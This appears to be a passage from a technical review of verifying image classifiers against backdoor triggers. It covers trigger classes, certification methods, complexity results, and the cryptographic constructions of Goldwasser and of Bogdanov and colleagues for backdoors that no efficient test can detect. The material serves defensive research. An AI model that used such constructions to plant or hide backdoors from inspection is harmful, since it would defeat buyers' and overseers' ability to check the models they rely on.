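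Zeng and colleagues already combine images in this way, but only after fixing the linear bounds for each image separately. RACoon adjusts the slopes of those bounds and the weights together, so that the bounds suit the joint question. In one test on a pair of digit images, choosing the slopes separately gave a joint bound of −0.05, which proves nothing, while choosing them jointly gave a positive bound. Over batches of 20 digits or 10 small colour photographs, RACoon raised the guaranteed accuracy by up to 16.5% and 22% respectively. Twenty digits took less than eight seconds on a network that is large by the standards of this field. Banerjee and Singh state that the method can fail to prove true properties and does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

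The same mathematics would apply to patches. For a 3 × 3 patch, nine pixels would start at mid-grey and could change by up to 0.5 while the others stayed fixed, so the sum over j in G would have nine terms. The mixed-integer program could then directly bound how many images in a batch one patch can attack, without a test over hundreds of small draws. It would still have to run for every position and target label. The experiments in both papers concern changes spread over the whole image, so how tight the bounds would be for patches is unknown.

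### Successors to the 2022 methods

A literature search up to October 2026 found no later method that proves the absence of patch triggers at a stated success rate, and none that has repeated the proofs of Pham and Sun on larger networks. The tools such a method would need have improved. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) names an earlier system, RABBit, that added case splitting to the verification of universal perturbations. RABBit splits on the states of individual units, while the 2026 method splits on the difference between a unit's values in two runs, which the paper argues narrows the joint bounds faster. However, the 2026 method verifies global robustness, so it does not deal with a trigger shared by many images.

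Better proofs for single images would also help, because a trigger can be ruled out by counting the images proved to resist every patch and showing that there are enough of them. Progress on patch robustness, the subject of *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), can therefore help certify that a network has no trigger. This method only works for networks that are already fairly robust. For other networks, the bounds have to stay tight across many images at once. For very large models, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, calls rigorous proof a "grand challenge".

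## Which triggers does such a proof leave out?

A certificate covers the triggers in its definition and no others. Pham and Sun's proofs range over small patches at a fixed position, so a network can pass them and still have a backdoor that responds to a colour filter or a pair of glasses. To compare such triggers, it helps to treat a trigger as a function g that turns an ordinary image into a triggered one. A certificate then states that

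there is no g in G for which the share of x in X with label(g(x)) = target is θ or more,

where G is the class of triggers the verifier considered. One formula, given by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, covers many such functions. It sets pixel j to

g(x)ⱼ = (1 − mⱼ)xⱼ + mⱼτⱼ.

The mask m determines how much of each pixel the trigger replaces, and the pattern τ determines what replaces it. For a patch trigger, m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

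### Other shapes, single classes and blends

As the previous section explained, a proof for a covering square can miss a smaller, irregular trigger if it depends on combining several images. The formula suggests a way around this. Treat both m and τ as unknown, and write wⱼ for the product mⱼτⱼ. Then

g(x)ⱼ = xⱼ − mⱼxⱼ + wⱼ, with 0 ≤ wⱼ ≤ mⱼ ≤ 1.

Each xⱼ is a known number, so the expression is linear in the unknowns, and a tool based on linear bounds can treat it as an extra layer in front of the network. Setting mⱼ to 0 leaves pixel j unchanged, so the encoding covers every shape inside the square, but it uses 18 unknowns instead of 9. Pham and Sun do not use this encoding.

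Size is harder to deal with because the bounds become looser as more pixels are free to vary, and a 10 × 10 square has 100 free pixels. Pham and Sun warn that a covering square can be too big to give a conclusive answer. A trigger made of two small squares far apart does not fit in any small square. Verifying it directly means checking 228,150 pairs of positions on a digit image, compared with 676 positions for a single square.

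For a backdoor that works on only one class of images, the constraint stays the same and the population X shrinks to that class. Ten digits give 90 pairs of source and target labels, each with its own certificate. Gu and colleagues also described an attack that succeeds with any wrong label. Each image then has nine possible wrong labels, so for five images the solver has to exclude 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations. Pham and Sun expect these constraints to be harder to solve. The mixed-integer program of Zeng and colleagues already handles this attack, since it counts any wrong label as a failure.

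A blended trigger mixes a pattern into the image at some strength α. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) used a Hello Kitty picture at α = 0.2. If α is known, every mⱼ in the blended area equals α and only the pattern τ is unknown. Blending is linear, so Pham and Sun expect it to add no complexity. A faint patch should be easier to exclude than an opaque one, because each pixel can vary only over a range of width α rather than from 0 to 1.

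Most blends, however, cover the whole image. At α = 0.2, each of a digit's 784 pixels can vary by up to 25.5/255 in either direction around a faded copy of the image. This variation is the same for every image, so the joint program of Zeng and colleagues could be run on the faded copies. On unfaded digits, Zeng and colleagues tested networks trained on images altered by up to 32/255 per pixel. Against shared changes of that size, they guaranteed an accuracy of 44.3% and 67.0% for the two smaller networks and 0% for the largest. These results suggest that a useful proof against whole-image blends is plausible for small networks trained this way and unlikely for others.

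### Warps, reflections and filters

The WaNet attack bends the image slightly. Abad and colleagues generated the bend from a 4 × 4 grid of control points, which gives 32 unknowns if each point has a horizontal and a vertical shift. A blend has far more unknowns, but those of the bend enter the calculation differently because they determine where each pixel's value comes from.

If an image of one white pixel on a black background shifts sideways by a fraction s of a pixel, linear interpolation gives the pixel's original position the value 1 − |s|. With a vertical shift r as well, the value is (1 − |s|)(1 − |r|), a product of two unknowns. A verifier has to enclose such curved functions between straight lines at every pixel before it reaches the network's first layer, and the gaps then grow from layer to layer. A proof may still be possible, since *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal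 Perturbations* cites work by Yang and colleagues on a provable defence against geometric transformations. But nobody seems to have published a certificate against an unknown warp shared by many images.

Reflections are harder to describe. The attack adds a second picture so that it looks like a reflection in glass, and Pham and Sun point out that a verifier would need the reflection's position. Tao and colleagues treat a reflection as a mask with a limit on its strength. A verifier could allow every mask and pattern within that limit. This is sound, but it includes many patterns that no pane of glass could produce. The problem also becomes a whole-image blend again, with twice as many unknowns, and the verifier would return "unknown" on most networks.

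Some triggers are filters that alter the style of a photograph. Tao and colleagues measure how much such a filter changes the internal features of a separate encoder network, so a proof about these triggers would have to cover the encoder as well as the classifier.

Nobody can be sure that a list of trigger classes is complete, either. Tao and colleagues tried triggers that make a fixed change to the image's frequency spectrum, a class that was absent from the 20 attacks they had studied and that a certificate for patches would not cover. They found working triggers of this kind in 20 untampered networks, with an average success rate of 89.4%.

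### Ordinary objects

Glasses and hats are practical triggers because an attacker can wear them in front of a camera. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) planted 50 such accessories as triggers, one per network, including sunglasses, hats and false moustaches, and then tried to recover each one. Their method first computes an arbitrary pattern that produces the target label, then looks for the most similar item in a collection of 50 accessory pictures. In 92% of the networks, the best item fooled the network on more than 80% of images. The search covers only this collection, so a failed search gives no evidence about objects outside it.

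In these experiments the "object" was a flat picture pasted onto a face at some position and scale. A program can rule out one such picture without a verifier by trying every position and a list of sizes on every test image. Real sunglasses tilt with the head, cast a shadow, reflect the room and sit differently on each nose. To model them, the function g would need the shape of the face, the lighting and the camera as inputs, but a test set contains only photographs. A rendering program could supply the missing inputs, but the certificate would then cover only glasses as that program draws them, and a different program would give a different class G.

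Over-approximation does not help here. A verifier could let every pixel around the eyes take any value, which would include all glasses. But it would also include another person's eyes, and a face recogniser without a backdoor may well change its answer when the eyes change, in which case the statement to be proved would be false for a good network.

Tao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they defined a backdoor. Their general definition requires that the trigger leave a human's classification of the image unchanged, with the human represented by a function. They concede that this function is unrealistic and replace it with a limit on distance in some chosen space. For patches, the number of changed pixels is a reasonable measure of distance, but researchers have no agreed measure that separates "the same man in sunglasses" from "a different man".

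### A different trigger for every image

Pham and Sun do not cover input-specific triggers, whose pattern depends on the image. Adversarial attacks, which search for a small change that flips the label of one image, are a restricted way of generating these triggers. Pham and Sun infer that verifying the absence of input-specific triggers includes verifying local robustness, and is probably much more complicated.

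The definition of G allows a check of this argument. Suppose g can be any function that turns x into some member of D(x), the set of allowed altered versions of x. The attacker can then choose the best alteration for each image separately, so the highest possible success rate is

the share of x in X for which some x′ in D(x) has label(x′) = target.

In the two-pixel network from the first section, no single value of t attacks both images, but a function that sets t to 1 on the black image and 0 on the white one does, so its success rate is 1.

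If X contains a single image, trigger absence for every wrong target label is exactly local robustness at that image. A program that solved the trigger problem for every population would therefore also solve the robustness problem, and in this sense Pham and Sun are right. A typical certificate implies much less. With 10,000 images and θ = 0.9, it guarantees only that a trigger can push fewer than 9,000 of them to the target label, so the trigger has to fail on just 1,001. To imply local robustness at every image, θ would have to be as low as 1/10,000, with a certificate for each target label.

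The formula also suggests that the problem may be less complex than expected. Since the images no longer share an unknown, an ordinary robustness tool can check them one at a time and count the results. The image-by-image baseline of Zeng and colleagues already certifies against input-specific triggers that change no pixel by more than ε. However, the statement to be proved is usually false for networks without special training.

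Real attackers are more restricted than this. The Input-Aware attack, for instance, computes its triggers with a generator network trained alongside the classifier. Limiting the class G to what a generator of some fixed size can compute would give the attacker more freedom than one shared patch does, but not complete freedom. Pham and Sun call the input-specific problem "not yet clearly defined", and defining it requires a limit of this kind.

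### Triggers that nobody planted

A verifier can also report a trigger in a network that no attacker has modified. With the threshold θ set to 0.8, Pham and Sun's search found working patches for target labels 2 and 5 in a small tanh network trained on clean digits. They suggest that the low threshold and the known existence of universal perturbations may explain this.

Larger networks have many more triggers. Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained networks, most of them image classifiers, and found 315 triggers, with at least one in every network. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target label. That patch covers just under 1% of the picture, slightly less than a 3 × 3 square covers on a digit. For this classifier, the claim that no patch of that size reaches θ = 0.9 is false, so even a better verifier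 could not prove it. Across 20 classifiers of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, the best patches had an average success rate of 88.3% and the best blends 86.4%. Warps averaged only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that warp triggers do not occur naturally.

A verifier therefore detects a vulnerability but not whether somebody intended it. Tao and colleagues argue for treating intended and unintended vulnerabilities alike because an attacker can exploit both equally. The attacker they consider needs the trained network and a few sample images. Keeping the weights secret may not help much, since triggers built on three networks still worked, in most cases, on more than 70% of images when tried on other networks trained on the same data.

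Planted and natural backdoors are still worth distinguishing, because a buyer who treats every trigger as sabotage will accuse honest suppliers. When Raj and colleagues flagged every face network with a trigger above an 80% fooling rate, they flagged half of the clean ones. The two kinds also call for different remedies. Fine-pruning, which removes units that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains briefly, was designed for planted backdoors and hardly affected the natural ones. Retraining against newly generated patches worked better, cutting the success rate of patch triggers on one network from 95.0% to 26.9%, though it lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

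Some of these triggers may not be flaws. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) found in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that the universal perturbations that still fool a hardened network are clearly visible and show patterns of the target scene. If a perturbation adds enough of a bird to a picture of a car, "bird" is a reasonable answer. It is also hard to call a trigger a backdoor when it replaces half the image, since Tao and colleagues found that triggers allowed to do so had an average success rate of 99.95% on clean networks.

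It seems right for a certificate to treat the two alike if G is too small to contain a recognisable picture of the target. Finding a trigger is a reason to investigate the supplier, but without other evidence it proves very little about whether to trust them.

### Blocking the known trigger

Abad and colleagues tested whether other inputs could still activate a backdoor after a defender had found the planted trigger and retrained the network until that trigger stopped working. They planted four kinds of backdoor in two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, using three collections of small photographs and poisoning 5% or 10% of the training images. For each backdoored network, they averaged the internal features over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "backdoor direction". They then searched for a small change to each test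 image that both raised the target label's score and moved the features in this direction.

Before any repair, such changes made six of the eight CIFAR-10 networks with 10% poisoning assign the target label to more than 99% of images. The rates for the other two, which had Input-Aware backdoors, were 92.4% and 98.0%. Abad and colleagues then repaired ResNet-18 networks with two existing methods, BAN and NAD. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its units, and NAD retrains it to match the internal attention of a clean network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 after each repair.

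| Planted trigger | Known trigger, after BAN | New changes, after BAN | Known trigger, after NAD | New changes, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A tenth of the images belong to the target class, so most of the figures for the known trigger are at about chance level, and by the usual test the backdoor has been removed.

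It is less clear how much of the remaining success is due to the backdoor. The search makes a separate change for each image, so by the formula for input-specific triggers, a high success rate may only show that the network lacks local robustness. An ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well in many settings. On the CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor, it reached 99.9% with changes of up to 32/255, against 99.8% for the guided search. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers do nothing on clean networks, but they don't report running either attack on those networks, so some or all of the success after repair could be ordinary adversarial vulnerability. They leave for future work the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many images.

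The searches for patches and objects give better evidence of shared alternatives. The patches that Sun and colleagues recovered from poisoned digit networks worked on about 95% of images but did not necessarily match the planted square. In the face networks of Raj and colleagues, 92% of the recovered accessories worked on most images, but the planted type and colour were among the top five candidates only 74% of the time. Some of these could be natural triggers, since many natural triggers turned up in clean networks.

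A proof that excludes one named trigger is therefore of little use, and running the network on test images stamped with that trigger is enough to check for it without a verifier. After a repair, the buyer needs a new certificate that covers the whole class of triggers. A certificate for all 3 × 3 patches would exclude every alternative patch of that size, but the faint changes that Abad and colleagues used spread over the whole image and need a second certificate.

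A proof against patches and a proof against faint changes would not together exclude a trigger that combines a patch with a faint change. Raj and colleagues built backdoors with combined triggers made from pairs of accessories, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie. The attack is designed so that the network recognises the wearer correctly with either item alone, so a proof that excluded each accessory separately would not have ruled out the backdoor.

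## How hard is it to decide whether a network has a trigger?

The proof attempts described so far took hours on small networks, and many ended in "unknown". Better algorithms may help, but how much depends on how hard the problem is. Complexity theory measures this by how fast the running time has to grow, in the worst case, with the size of the problem, such as the number of weights and pixels. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time.

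### "There is" and "for every"

Many problems that seem to lie outside P ask whether there is a u with some property that is quick to check. Problems of this form make up the class NP. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a logical formula with true-or-false variables has a setting of those variables that makes it true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, but checking any one is quick. Problems that ask whether every u has such a property make up the class co-NP. The standard example is whether a formula is true under every setting.

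*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) defines these classes by their quantifiers and then stacks the quantifiers to get higher classes. The next class up is Σ₂ᵖ, whose problems have the form

there is a u such that, for every v, R(u, v) holds,

where R is quick to check. It resembles a game in which one player chooses u and the opponent answers with v. Even if somebody hands over a winning u, checking it means considering every answer, which is a co-NP question in itself. Adding more alternations gives further levels, and together they form the polynomial hierarchy.

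A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ, but most researchers believe they do. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) observe that "there is, for every" problems about formulas are also much harder to solve in practice than satisfiability.

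### Robustness of a single image

An attack on one image exists if there is an allowed alteration that changes the label, so finding attacks is an NP question and proving robustness is a co-NP question. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether some input violates a linear property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their argument turns a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and a clause "a or b or c" becomes

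1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The last unit adds up the clauses, and its total equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies all of them.

The proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired. Inputs can lie between 0 and 1, and the extra units that Katz and colleagues added to exclude such values let some through. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with

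ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. To show that the problem belongs to NP, they guess whether each ReLU unit passes or blocks its input. The network is then linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists. It follows that the problem is in P for networks with a fixed number of ReLU units, however many inputs they have. Otherwise it stays NP-complete even with one hidden layer and one output.

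Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial attack exists is NP-complete, so proving local robustness is co-NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) found in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification remains NP-complete even when arithmetic is rounded to a fixed precision.

### One trigger for every input

Wurm's trigger problem has the form given in the first section, which is to decide whether some patch gives every allowed input the target label. Each patch pixel takes its value from a finite list G, and linear inequalities describe the set A of allowed inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof that it belongs to Σ₂ᵖ is short. For a fixed patch, deciding whether every input carrying it gets the target label is an ordinary verification problem and therefore in co-NP. The trigger problem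 is to decide whether there is a patch that satisfies this co-NP condition, and problems of that form are in Σ₂ᵖ.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. It starts from a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, which is to decide, for a formula φ with two groups of variables, u and v, whether some setting of u makes φ false for every setting of v. Wurm builds a network in which the patch pixels represent u and the remaining pixels represent v. A rival label's score is the number of clauses the input satisfies. If φ has m clauses, the target label's score is fixed at m − ½, so the target wins unless the input satisfies every clause. A patch therefore works on all inputs exactly when its setting of u makes φ unsatisfiable.

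Take one variable of each kind and the formula

φ = (u or v) and (not u or not v),

which is true when u and v differ. The network has a patch pixel p for u and another pixel q for v. Its first units compute how true each literal is:

- "u" has the value 2 ReLU(p − ½) − 2 ReLU(p − 1)
- "not u" has the value 2 ReLU(½ − p) − 2 ReLU(−p)

At p = 1 these values are 1 and 0, and at p = 0 they are 0 and 1. Pixel q works the same way for v. The value of each clause is the sum of its two literals' values, capped at 1, and M is the sum of the two clause values. The target's score is 1.5.

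| Patch pixel | M when q = 0 | M when q = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1 | 2 | fails at q = 1 |
| p = 1 | 2 | 1 | fails at q = 0 |

If G contains only 0 and 1, this network has no trigger, because v can always differ from the value the attacker picks for u. Changing the second clause to (u or not v) gives a network with a trigger. Setting p to 0 then leaves the clauses "v" and "not v", which cannot both be true, so M never exceeds 1 and the network always predicts the target.

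The "for every" also covers inputs in which q lies between 0 and 1. Wurm shows that for these inputs, M is never higher than the number of clauses satisfied after rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. A patch that works on every black-and-white input therefore also works on inputs with in-between values.

Wurm's paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026 and lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it. Wurm used a language model to propose some of the formal definitions and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself. The proof of this theorem is short enough to check by hand, and the theorem fits earlier results. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers small sets of an input's features that fix a network's answer whatever the other features are. Finding such a set is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and checking a given one is co-NP-complete.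 In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Marro and Lombardi found that choosing weights that make a network robust on even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete too.

### What robustness queries cannot decide

A complete robustness verifier solves co-NP problems. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no backdoor scanner whose number of calls to such a verifier grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can correctly decide whether a trigger exists in every network.

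A scanner can decide the question by making one call for every possible patch, but the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the patch. A 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey levels has 256⁹ possible versions, and complexity theory treats any fixed number as a constant. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to patches of one fixed size, but nobody could make that many calls in practice.

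The theorem also depends on what "every input" means. In Wurm's proof, A contains every possible assignment of real numbers to the pixels. Pham and Sun work with finite sets of test images. With a finite set, one can check a given patch quickly by running the network on each image and counting the successes. Deciding whether some patch reaches a success rate θ on the set is therefore an NP problem, and proving that none does is a co-NP problem, as is proving robustness.

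Wurm seems to claim too much when he presents his theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of what Pham and Sun do. He describes their outer procedure as a search over candidate triggers, but it draws random sets of images and accepts a small risk of a wrong answer, which a complete decision method cannot do. The theorem doesn't cover success rates over an infinite population, and Wurm lists questions about proportions among his open problems.

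### Patch values between 0 and 1

The proof fails if patch pixels can take any real value. In the example, setting p to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" zero. M is then 1 when q is 0 or 1, and no higher in between, so the target always wins. The network has a trigger at p = ½ even though the formula has no suitable u. Wurm describes this as the attacker abstaining, because the patch assigns the variable neither truth value.

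The continuous version still belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, but Wurm leaves open whether it is complete for the class. A small change to the network appears to repair the proof. The change adds 4d to the rival's score, where d is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. At p = ½, the rival's score rises from 1 to 3, and the patch fails. At p = 0.1 and q = 1, the clauses add up to 1.8 and the penalty is 0.4, so the patch fails there too. In general, moving a patch pixel a distance d away from 0 or 1 lowers each clause that depends on it by at most 2d. With m clauses, a penalty of 2m × d for each patch pixel offsets this loss. If this argument is right, deciding whether a continuous trigger exists is just as hard in the worst case.

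Many detection tools reconstruct triggers by gradient descent over continuous pixel values. Based on the gap between the two versions, Wurm suggests that these tools may settle on in-between values that no real image could contain. This would help explain why they find "triggers" that nobody planted.

His explanation is possible, but the example supports it only if every pixel must be black or white. An ordinary image has 256 grey levels, and level 127 is 127/255, or about 0.498. At that value M is at most about 1.004, so a real image can carry this trigger. Reported triggers may also be real, like those Tao and colleagues found in untampered networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single, nearly invisible change made the best classifiers of the time misclassify most natural images. A tool can determine whether a reported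 trigger is real by rounding the patch to values that an image can hold and running the network again.

Proofs of absence like Pham and Sun's don't have this problem, because they cover every value from 0 to 1, including all 256 grey levels.

### Uncertain weights

A buyer might want a certificate to cover small deviations from the weights the verifier checked, since an attacker can flip bits in the memory that holds the weights, and analog chips store each weight only approximately. Wurm considers a network whose weights can each vary within an interval, and asks whether some choice of weights and some allowed input lead to an unsafe output.

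He proves that this question is complete for the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), a problem belongs to ∃ℝ if an idealised computer that calculates with exact real numbers can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP requires a solution that can be written down, whereas a solution of x² = 2 has infinitely many digits. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger.

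The result holds even for networks without ReLU units, in which every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. With fixed weights, such a network is linear and verification is in P. With uncertain weights, an input of 1 that passes through weights a and b becomes ab, a product of two unknowns. Wurm uses such products to encode equations of the form ab = 1, and sums of outputs to encode a + b = c. These two kinds of equation can express every problem in the class.

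The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when the intervals narrow as the network grows, so no mixed-integer program of polynomial size can express the problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The proof requires that the network use some stored weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm does not settle the cases where each weight is used only once or only one weight is faulty. The result also matters less for digital memory, where each weight has a finite number of possible values. The question is then in NP again, because an algorithm can guess the weights and solve an ordinary verification problem.

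### Networks that are easy to verify

All these results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs are built to encode logical formulas rather than trained. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise naturally. The theorems also don't provide a method for hiding a backdoor, which requires cryptography.

Some networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues verified networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. The units in each network have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, but the search needed far fewer than 300 nested case splits for every property. The time depended heavily on the property. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours)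 when it could change by up to 0.1.

The difficulty extends beyond a few rare networks. Wurm cites a 2026 result by Soltanalian, who added a little random noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network. Even then, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently.

A verifier can avoid the worst case by giving up completeness. Pham and Sun put a time limit on their solver calls, so their method's running time depends mainly on computing the bounds, which takes polynomial time.

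Designers can also choose networks that are easy to verify. Wurm gives an example from credit scoring, where regulators may require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Checking this for an arbitrary ReLU network is co-NP-complete, but designers can build networks that have the property by construction. For robustness, certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective so that those bounds are tight on the finished network. A buyer who wants proof that a network has no triggers can therefore ask the supplier to train it to be easy to verify.

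## Can a backdoor be hidden from every efficient test?

For some training procedures, an attacker can use cryptography to produce backdoored networks that no efficient test can tell from honest ones. Worst-case hardness alone does not establish this, because the networks that suppliers actually deliver might all be easy to check. Wurm points out that the cryptographic result and his own theorem on triggers do not imply each other. His theorem is about the hardest networks, whereas the cryptographic result concerns only the networks that one particular attack produces.

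### Testers who query and testers who read the weights

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own data, but will find it much harder to tell whether the company can get any application approved by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

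In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. Backdoor trains a classifier h̃ with the labels −1 and 1, and also returns a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Whoever holds the key can therefore flip an input's label with a change of size at most γ. Activate, with the key fixed, is a trigger function g like those in the section on trigger classes.

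Undetectability compares Backdoor with an honest training procedure, Train. Both use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks. A test A receives one network and outputs 0 or 1. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every distribution of training data and every polynomial-time test A, the absolute value of

P[A(h) = 1] − P[A(h̃) = 1]

is negligible, where h comes from Train and h̃ from Backdoor. This value is the test's advantage. A test that answers at random has an advantage of 0, and a test that is always right has an advantage of 1. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed c as n grows. Here n is the security parameter, which plays the same role as the length of a cryptographic key.

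The definition has two main versions. In black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while in white-box undetectability it receives the complete network, including every weight. The verifiers in the earlier sections all read the weights, so only white-box results limit them directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key produce new ones.

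### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Their black-box theorem shows that every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography requires them. The trigger differs from input to input and changes at most n + 1 input values, where n is the length of a digital signature.

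Reading the weights may reveal that the network has this backdoor, because the theorem does not guarantee that its presence is hidden from a white-box tester. But even with all the weights, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. An efficient tool that searches for triggers will therefore not find the planted ones. If the original network had no triggers, an efficient sound verifier can only answer "unknown" for the backdoored network.

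The white-box theorem is much narrower. It covers random Fourier features, a method that produces networks with a single hidden layer of cosine units. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, so training sets only the output layer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rest on the same kind of assumption. It also requires the trained output layer to keep every input a minimum distance from the boundary between the two labels.

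Under these assumptions, no efficient test can recognise the backdoor, even if it receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of an input's d values, where c is any whole number the attacker chooses in advance.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, but they only sketch the proof. The result relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden a modest group of points that are all connected to each other. This backdoor can only produce the positive label.

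In both white-box results, the trigger is one fixed vector added to every input. Anyone who obtains an original input and its triggered copy can subtract the original from the copy to recover the trigger and use it themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power does not reveal

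Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that the tester has limited time. Their theorem also covers networks of any depth, subject to three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random matrix with normally distributed entries, which gives m numbers, fewer than n. Training never changes this matrix.
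- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel levels from 0 to 255.

The condition on distances rules out ordinary ReLU units but allows "leaky" ones, which only scale negative numbers down. It also requires the network to output at least m numbers, because a map into fewer dimensions has to bring some distant points together. A digit classifier with ten scores could satisfy the condition only if m were at most 10. The theorem better suits networks that turn a picture into a long list of features, as face recognition systems do.

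For every efficient training algorithm that meets the constraints, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that there is an efficient backdoored version that also returns a key z. The total variation distance between the networks from the two versions is at most about

√(m/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any test can achieve, however long it runs.

The key gives its holder an unusual power. For any input x, the outputs for x and x + z are almost identical. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any two inputs whose outputs are nearly that close. The closest pair that others can find is further apart than the key holder's by a factor of at least about

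2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

If n = 784 and m = 28, and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the largest possible advantage is roughly 0.19, and the key holder's pairs are closer by a factor of about 1.8 million divided by β. An advantage of 0.19 is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can reach an advantage of order √(m/n), so somebody who could inspect many networks from one supplier might gather real evidence, though a buyer normally has only one network.

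This makes the network produce similar outputs for two different inputs. It does not force a target label, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used so far. In an experiment with clothing pictures, the network's outputs for an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer than its outputs for two ordinary ankle boots. Bogdanov and colleagues argue that such pairs could cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems.

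Their proof also guarantees that the key gives its holder a power nobody else has. The 2022 result on random Fourier features does not guarantee this. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on those networks than the key provides.

### Why an efficient verifier must refuse honest networks

Suppose a verifier V receives a finished network and either certifies that it has no trigger in some class G or declines to certify it. White-box undetectability then limits V as follows.

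1. V is sound, so it never certifies a network that has a trigger in G.
2. Every network from Backdoor has such a trigger. V therefore certifies a backdoored network with probability 0.
3. V runs in polynomial time and uses only the network, so it is one of the tests in the definition of undetectability.
4. The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to Train, so V's chances of certifying an honest network and a backdoored one differ by a negligible amount.

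V therefore certifies a network from Train with only negligible probability. If V certified even one honest network in a thousand, checking whether V issues a certificate would be a test with an advantage of 0.001, which would contradict step 4 once n is large enough.

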